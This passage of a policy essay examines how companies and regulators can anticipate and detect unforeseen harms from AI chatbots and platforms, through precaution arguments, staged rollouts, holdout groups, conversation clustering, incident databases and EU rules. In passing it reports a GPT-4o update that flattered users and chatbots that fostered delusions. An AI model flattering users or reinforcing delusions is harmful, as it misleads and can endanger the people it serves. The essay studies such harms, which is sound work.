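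Despite these limits, the estimate makes part of the assumption testable. Without such a test, someone who believes in hidden harm can always say that it hasn't appeared yet. A company that calculates the estimate every month, with fixed categories, can see whether new types of incident are becoming rarer. If their share falls from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent and stays there until the next major update, the company has less reason to keep looking for them.

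### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Some versions of the precautionary principle require people to avoid an action unless they can show it is safe. Sunstein argues that such a rule is paralysing, because doing nothing also carries risks. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from its side effects but may let others die of the disease it treats. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

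In the DelusionEval tests, the chatbot GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour much less often than GPT-4o. A company that had held back the newer model for fear of unspecified harms would have kept people on a model with a known, serious harm. Unspecified harms could result from releasing the newer model or from keeping the old one, so their possibility is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

However, they do favour choices that are easy to undo. Suppose a feature is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or −10. If the company can never remove it, its expected value is zero. If the company can remove it after losing only 1, its expected value is 4.5, half of 10 minus half of 1. The company gains this advantage without knowing what the harm might be, as long as it notices the harm in time. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule that forbids any action with possible unknown harms,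 but not a preference for reversible actions. He also accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided people weigh the cost and the new risks that the precautions create.

### Welcome surprises and false alarms

Unforeseen effects can be good. Merton warned in 1936 against equating "unforeseen" with "undesirable". The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform claim far too readily that it will backfire. His examples of welcome side effects include military service that taught conscripts to read and compulsory schooling that made it easier for mothers to take jobs. Similarly, a chatbot built for office work may comfort someone who can't sleep or help a shy person practise a difficult conversation.

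Hirschman suggested that planners often underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so ignorance can lead people to start worthwhile projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on about 2,000 investment projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016) and found that disappointing surprises were far more common than happy ones. Their evidence concerns costs and benefits that planners had tried to forecast, so it doesn't show that side effects on other people are usually bad.

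Econlib's *The Valence of Unintended Consequences* distinguishes arguments based on particular cases from arguments about how institutions work. The institutional kind seems more promising here. A product's maker can advertise an unexpected benefit and charge for it, so it has good reason to look for one. If the unexpected effect harms someone else, the maker may lose money by finding it. Even if good and bad surprises are equally common, companies will tend to develop the good ones and overlook the bad.

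Preparing for harm can be worthwhile even if good surprises are more common. If a product has nine unexpected benefits worth $10 million each and one unexpected harm that costs $30 million, it does $60 million more good than harm. Spending $5 million to prevent the harm would still save a net $25 million. The preparation would not be worthwhile if it also prevented the benefits, as a ban would.

A last objection comes from the history of media. The psychologist Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with a 1941 study, which concluded that more than half of the children it examined were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. Orben argues that alarm follows a cycle. People worry about a new medium, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch instead of building on research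 into earlier media. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology draws the public's attention away.

Orben's history is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence. It also bears on the first premise, because a list of past harms drawn from newspapers will include some that never happened. But worries can fade because the medium was harmless, because people learned to live with it, or because they stopped paying attention. Some alarms, like those about leaded petrol and cigarettes, were right. Orben's cycle also resembles Collingridge's dilemma, since the scientific answers arrive too late to be useful. If researchers began measuring when a product was released, and used methods that carried over from one technology to the next, they could dismiss false alarms and confirm real ones sooner.

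### What the assumption can justify

A preparation costs *c* and saves *s* if a hidden harm exists. If the chance of such a harm is *p*, the preparation pays on average when *p* × *s* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*s*. The table uses invented figures for a product that brings $500 million in benefits and might do $100 million of hidden harm.

| Measure | Cost | Saving if the harm exists | Worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds |
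|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | $1 million | $40 million | 2.5% |
| Keeping the old version ready to restore | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Slower rollout | $10 million | $25 million | 40% |
| Ban | $500 million | $100 million | Never |

A general belief that popular products sometimes do unforeseen harm is enough to justify the measures that take little effort. A slower rollout needs a stronger case, because users have to wait for the benefits and some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. If a company can slow down without losing much, or has specific reasons for concern, a weaker case is enough. Bowles describes a related proposal by the designer Aza Raskin, in which regulation would become stricter as more people adopt a product. Small products would avoid most of the burden, but a small product with a large reach, such as a hiring program that every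 hospital uses, could escape the stricter rules.

Reserves for redress are different because they make sure people can get compensation for harm, rather than preventing it. Insurers already set money aside for events that have happened but nobody has reported yet. If customers usually file half of the claims for a year's events by the end of that year, and this year's claims total $10 million at year-end, the insurer will expect about another $10 million. An AI company has no such history for a new product, so its first reserve would be largely a guess, which it could revise as claims arrived.

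A ban could pass the test in the table if the imagined harm were large enough. If the possible harm were $100 billion, a probability above 0.5 per cent would be enough. But anyone can invent an equally large benefit that the ban would prevent, such as a cure for a disease. To justify the ban, its proponent therefore has to give reasons for the size and probability of a particular harm, and assuming an unnamed harm provides none.

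For the same reason, nobody can use the assumption to show that a given product is harmful. Even if we knew that a third of popular products did serious unforeseen harm, we couldn't tell from that whether a new chatbot was one of them. The states suing OpenAI will need evidence about ChatGPT itself, and so will OpenAI if it wants to show that its protections work.

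## Finding and correcting harm after release

Monitoring a product and keeping its old version ready take little effort, but they only help if somebody notices the harm. People can't search for a harm they haven't thought of, but they can keep comparisons and records in which an unexpected change would stand out, and then look for its cause. The table lists six ways to do this, with approximate times.

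| Method | What goes in | What it can detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Growing groups of users, with checks between stages | Failures that quickly affect individual users | Hours to weeks |
| Long-term holdout | A random group that stays on the old version | Slow changes in individual users | Months to years |
| Randomised regions | Whole towns or countries, some with the product and some without | Effects that need many users in one place | Months to years |
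| Analysis of conversations | Summaries of real chats, grouped by similarity | New kinds of use and misuse | Days to weeks |
| Incident database | News stories and other reports | Harms that happen as identifiable events | Weeks to years |
| Outside researchers | Platform data and the researchers' own questions | Harms the company hasn't looked for or hasn't published | Usually years |

### Releasing a product in stages

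In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to growing groups of users and checks the results between stages. It should write down a stopping rule before the first stage, such as "halt if complaints rise by a fifth", because a manager with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users in two days and recognised the problem two days after that, so more stages of a few hours each would not have helped.

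Suppose a harm affects one user in 100,000. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of users, *n*, that a stage needs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case:

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000.

Somebody also has to hear about the case. If one victim in ten reports the harm, the stage needs three million users.

The calculation assumes that the product caused every case. If the same harm already happens to ten people in 100,000 and the product raises this to 11, a release stage with 300,000 users will have about 33 cases instead of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even a company that knew the usual rate exactly would need about 11 million users to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the increase, if it accepted false alarms in one in 20 harmless releases.

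The size of the next stage also matters. By the same rule, if one stage produces no cases, a stage ten times as large should produce at most about 30 on average, but a stage a thousand times as large could produce 3,000.

Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a company tests for a difference ten times as the data accumulate and accepts a 5 per cent risk each time, its overall risk is about 19 per cent. A company following a good stopping rule therefore requires stronger evidence at each check than it would for a single test.

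An early stage of a release cannot reveal an effect that needs high adoption, however many people it includes. Suppose a navigation app causes jams only when at least 60 per cent of drivers use it. A stage with 10 per cent of a billion drivers would include 100 million people, enough to detect a harm that affects one in 33 million. But the app causes no jams at 10 per cent adoption, so the problem could appear only at a stage when most drivers already had the app.

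### Holdouts and randomised communities

A long-term holdout is a random group of users whom a company keeps on the old version for months or years. The company doesn't have to decide which harms to look for when it forms the group, because it can later compare these users with everyone else on anything it has recorded. But if it compares 200 unrelated measures, about ten will differ at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. The company can guard against this by searching for differences in one half of the holdout and checking whether they also appear in the other half.

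TikTok's use of a holdout shows how the method can go wrong. In 2021 the company began withholding from some users a feed change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that about 15 million people, or 10 per cent of TikTok's American users, went without the change so that the company could test whether it reduced time on the app. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. An internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73 per cent of them about sadness or personal struggles, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). The review noted that the protection had not taken effect for him "by design".

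TikTok confirmed in court that some users in its tests keep the original experience, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. One death can't show whether the feature would have helped, but comparing the two groups could. That is the best argument for having a holdout group, though it is much weaker if the group includes children or if the test is meant to measure how safety features affect viewing time. Medical trials usually have an independent board that can stop them if one group does clearly worse.

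The holdout was also far larger than that purpose required. Comparing about 80,000 people with everyone else on the app would have given TikTok an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in viewing time as small as a hundredth of a standard deviation. TikTok may have wanted to study small groups of users or rare outcomes, but a company that expects rare, serious harm in its control group has a strong reason to end the test early.

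An ordinary holdout group misses the effects that people have on each other, because its members live among users of the new version. Randomising whole communities avoids this. A navigation company could choose 10 of 20 towns at random and give its app to every driver in them, which would reveal any jams the app causes while it still has few users worldwide.

The drawback is a loss of precision, since people in one town have the same roads, weather and employers. If each town has *m* people and the correlation between two people in the same town is ρ, statisticians divide the total number of people by

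1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 20 towns of 50,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 between people in the same town, the design effect is 501. The million people then provide about as much information as 2,000 people picked independently, and adding towns helps much more than adding people to the same towns.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and so came close to running an experiment without meaning to. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared student surveys from colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Since much of a college joined at about the same time, the estimate includes the effect of other students' use. Facebook did not choose the colleges at random, so the result depends on the assumption that early and late colleges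 would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The study was published 18 years after Facebook launched.

Some effects spread between regions. Newspaper journalists write for the whole country, and developers collect training text from everywhere. If two regions share a recommender, data from users in one can change what it recommends in the other.

### Looking for patterns in conversations

OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users came from a process that starts by defining each harm. OpenAI maps out the types of harm, measures them, has outside experts review the definitions, changes the model, and measures again. This can count only what somebody has defined. To find something new, a company has to sort conversations without a list of harms. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*:

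1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups the summaries by similarity.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, since these might identify someone, and checks the rest for private details.
5. Analysts browse the groups without reading the original conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time would have let them all through. The accounts stood out only because their requests were so similar.

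Privacy protections limit what such a tool can find. Suppose it discards any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations. A harm that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations will then stay hidden until the company has analysed 100 million conversations, even if the grouping is perfect. The tool also can't detect anything that happens outside the chat, such as a user seeing less of their friends.

Once analysts have found and defined a harm, developers can test for it before the next release. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

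### Incident databases

Outsiders can't read a company's conversations, but they can collect reports of harm. The AI Incident Database had recorded more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. That month, Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used it to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm in practice (*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, 2025).

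| Mechanism | Intentional? | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose |
| Misuse | Yes | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions |
| Attack | Yes | A cyberattack changes what the system does |
| AI failure | No | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
| Failure of oversight | No | The people in charge of the system don't catch its mistakes |
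| Integration harm | No | The system works as intended, but in a setting it doesn't suit |

AI failures played a part in 89 of 200 randomly chosen incidents. This count reflects what journalists report, and Hoffmann expects it to omit many integration harms because they are less spectacular. The division by intention is also approximate, because Hoffmann treated doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. The unintentional half of the table therefore includes some harms that developers could easily have foreseen.

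Integration harm is the closest of the six to a system-level effect, and it can take years to notice. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, roughly doubling the earlier number. A 2024 evaluation found that, as a result, police were slower to reach people who called the emergency number and less likely to make an arrest. An examiner who only checked whether the microphones recognised gunshots would have missed this, because the harm was to callers elsewhere in the city.

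Sometimes a simple total is enough to expose a problem. When a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests for British visas, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings over three years. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. According to Hoffmann, nobody had analysed the decisions as a whole. A rule that stopped the system whenever it flagged more than, say, a fifth of candidates would have caught this in the first week, even if nobody knew what was wrong with the software.

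Trends in the database are harder to interpret than single cases because the number of recorded incidents depends on both how much harm occurs and how much of it journalists cover. If harm from chatbots fell by 20 per cent while the share that journalists covered doubled, the count would rise by 60 per cent. Hoffmann recommends making companies report incidents, which would reduce the dependence on news but still miss harms that don't involve a distinct event.

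### Duties that depend on reach

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these services must assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being. They must also take steps to reduce those risks and undergo independent audits. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that the companies choose their own auditors.

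The duty to open data to outsiders is the most useful one for harms that have not been named. A risk assessment contains only the risks that a company has thought of and is willing to write down, but researchers can bring their own questions. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others have a right to data that is already public on the service. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That would be a system-level effect, because newspapers could lose the income that pays for their reporting even if every summary were accurate.

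On 31 August 2026, the European Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, which it classed as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold, but it is unclear whether the law covers ordinary conversations. For example, Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine make an as yet untested argument that the DSA could cover such conversations, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function could count as one.

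If the narrow reading prevails, the law will not cover much of what makes chatbot harms hard to foresee, because flattery, emotional reliance and shared delusions mostly develop in conversation, without a web search.

The European Commission's recent cases concern older products. On 6 November 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a feedback loop in which users who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of them. Officials chose to examine videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because they believed the harm came from repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they spent two and a half years building their tools and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They also concluded that the "not interested" button stops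 working after a while.

The case suggests that investigators can find a feedback loop without examining the algorithm, since officials said they didn't need it. But they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from checking the result. Outsiders can't tell, for example, how far the investigation relied on automated accounts, which can exaggerate rabbit holes. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it.

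A second case concerns a risk that Meta had already identified. On 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. If the preliminary finding stands, recording the risk every year did little to reduce it. In both cases the maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Cases can also end by agreement, as when the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on reporting illegal posts and handling users' complaints (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

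The EU's AI Act also refers to reach, but relies on it less. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of serious harms that can spread at scale. In practice, the main criterion is the computing power used in training. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and may consider how many users they have. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, so the Act places some requirements on the models behind ChatGPT even if the DSA doesn't cover its conversations.

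Computing power is a poor guide to harms that depend on reach. Hoffmann found many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. A small model that screened every nurse in a country would never approach 10²⁵ operations. The Act separately regulates hiring software of any size as a high-risk use, but a weak model with wide reach in an unlisted field could fall outside both sets of rules.

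### Licences at each milestone

The DSA has a single threshold, which a company can cross without permission. Aza Raskin's idea of regulating products more strictly as they grow could go further. Under the version that the writer Rachel Botsman calls "permission at scale", as NAB Amplify summarises it, a company would have to renew its licence at 100,000 users, a million, a billion and so on, with each renewal depending on the product's good and bad effects so far. Raskin argues that people who can't foresee what a technology will do at scale shouldn't release it at scale.

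Taken literally, Raskin's argument would stop almost everything, including products that would do a great deal of good. The licence is more reasonable, because it permits growth in steps and gives companies a reason to measure their effects. It still has several weaknesses:

- Evidence from a million users can't reveal an effect that begins at a hundred million, so the regulator would be judging the past stage when it needed to judge the next one.
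- Companies change products between milestones, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.
- If a product needed five reviews of six months each on its way to a billion users, they would take two and a half years in total. Companies that were already that large would gain protection from new competitors.

A regulator could meet the second objection by requiring a review after major updates. It could also count market share as well as the number of users, so that a product with few users but a large share of its market would still be reviewed. No similar change would answer the first objection, although a regulator could ask for a trial in a few whole towns before the next milestone.

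### Why switching back is not enough

If a company finds a harm with one of these methods, restoring the old model may take only a day, but that model will then operate in a world that the new one has changed.

Users may still believe what a chatbot told them. The company would have to contact them to correct the harm, but it may not know who they are, and privacy rules may rightly have kept it from recording their identities.

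Producers are slow to adapt to a new ranking rule and slow to change back when it is reversed. In the invented example of a feed that favours angry posts, restoring the old rule would immediately cut the share of angry posts from 46 to 30 per cent, but it would fall further only as producers changed what they made. If producers undid half of the remaining change every six months, angry posts would still make up 12.5 per cent of the feed after a year and a half. The share might never return to the original 10 per cent, since a political party that has gained supporters through attacks has reasons to continue them.

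The data also outlast the model that produced them. If a recommender trains on the last 90 days of behaviour, half of its training data will still come from a bad version 45 days after the company withdraws that version. Generated text can last much longer, because developers may collect it from the web years later.

A company can make this easier by labelling its records with the version of the model that produced them, so that engineers can later leave out the bad ones. A correction can backfire, as the bedtime reminders did, so the company should also release it in stages and keep a holdout group without it, unless doing so would leave people exposed to a known danger.
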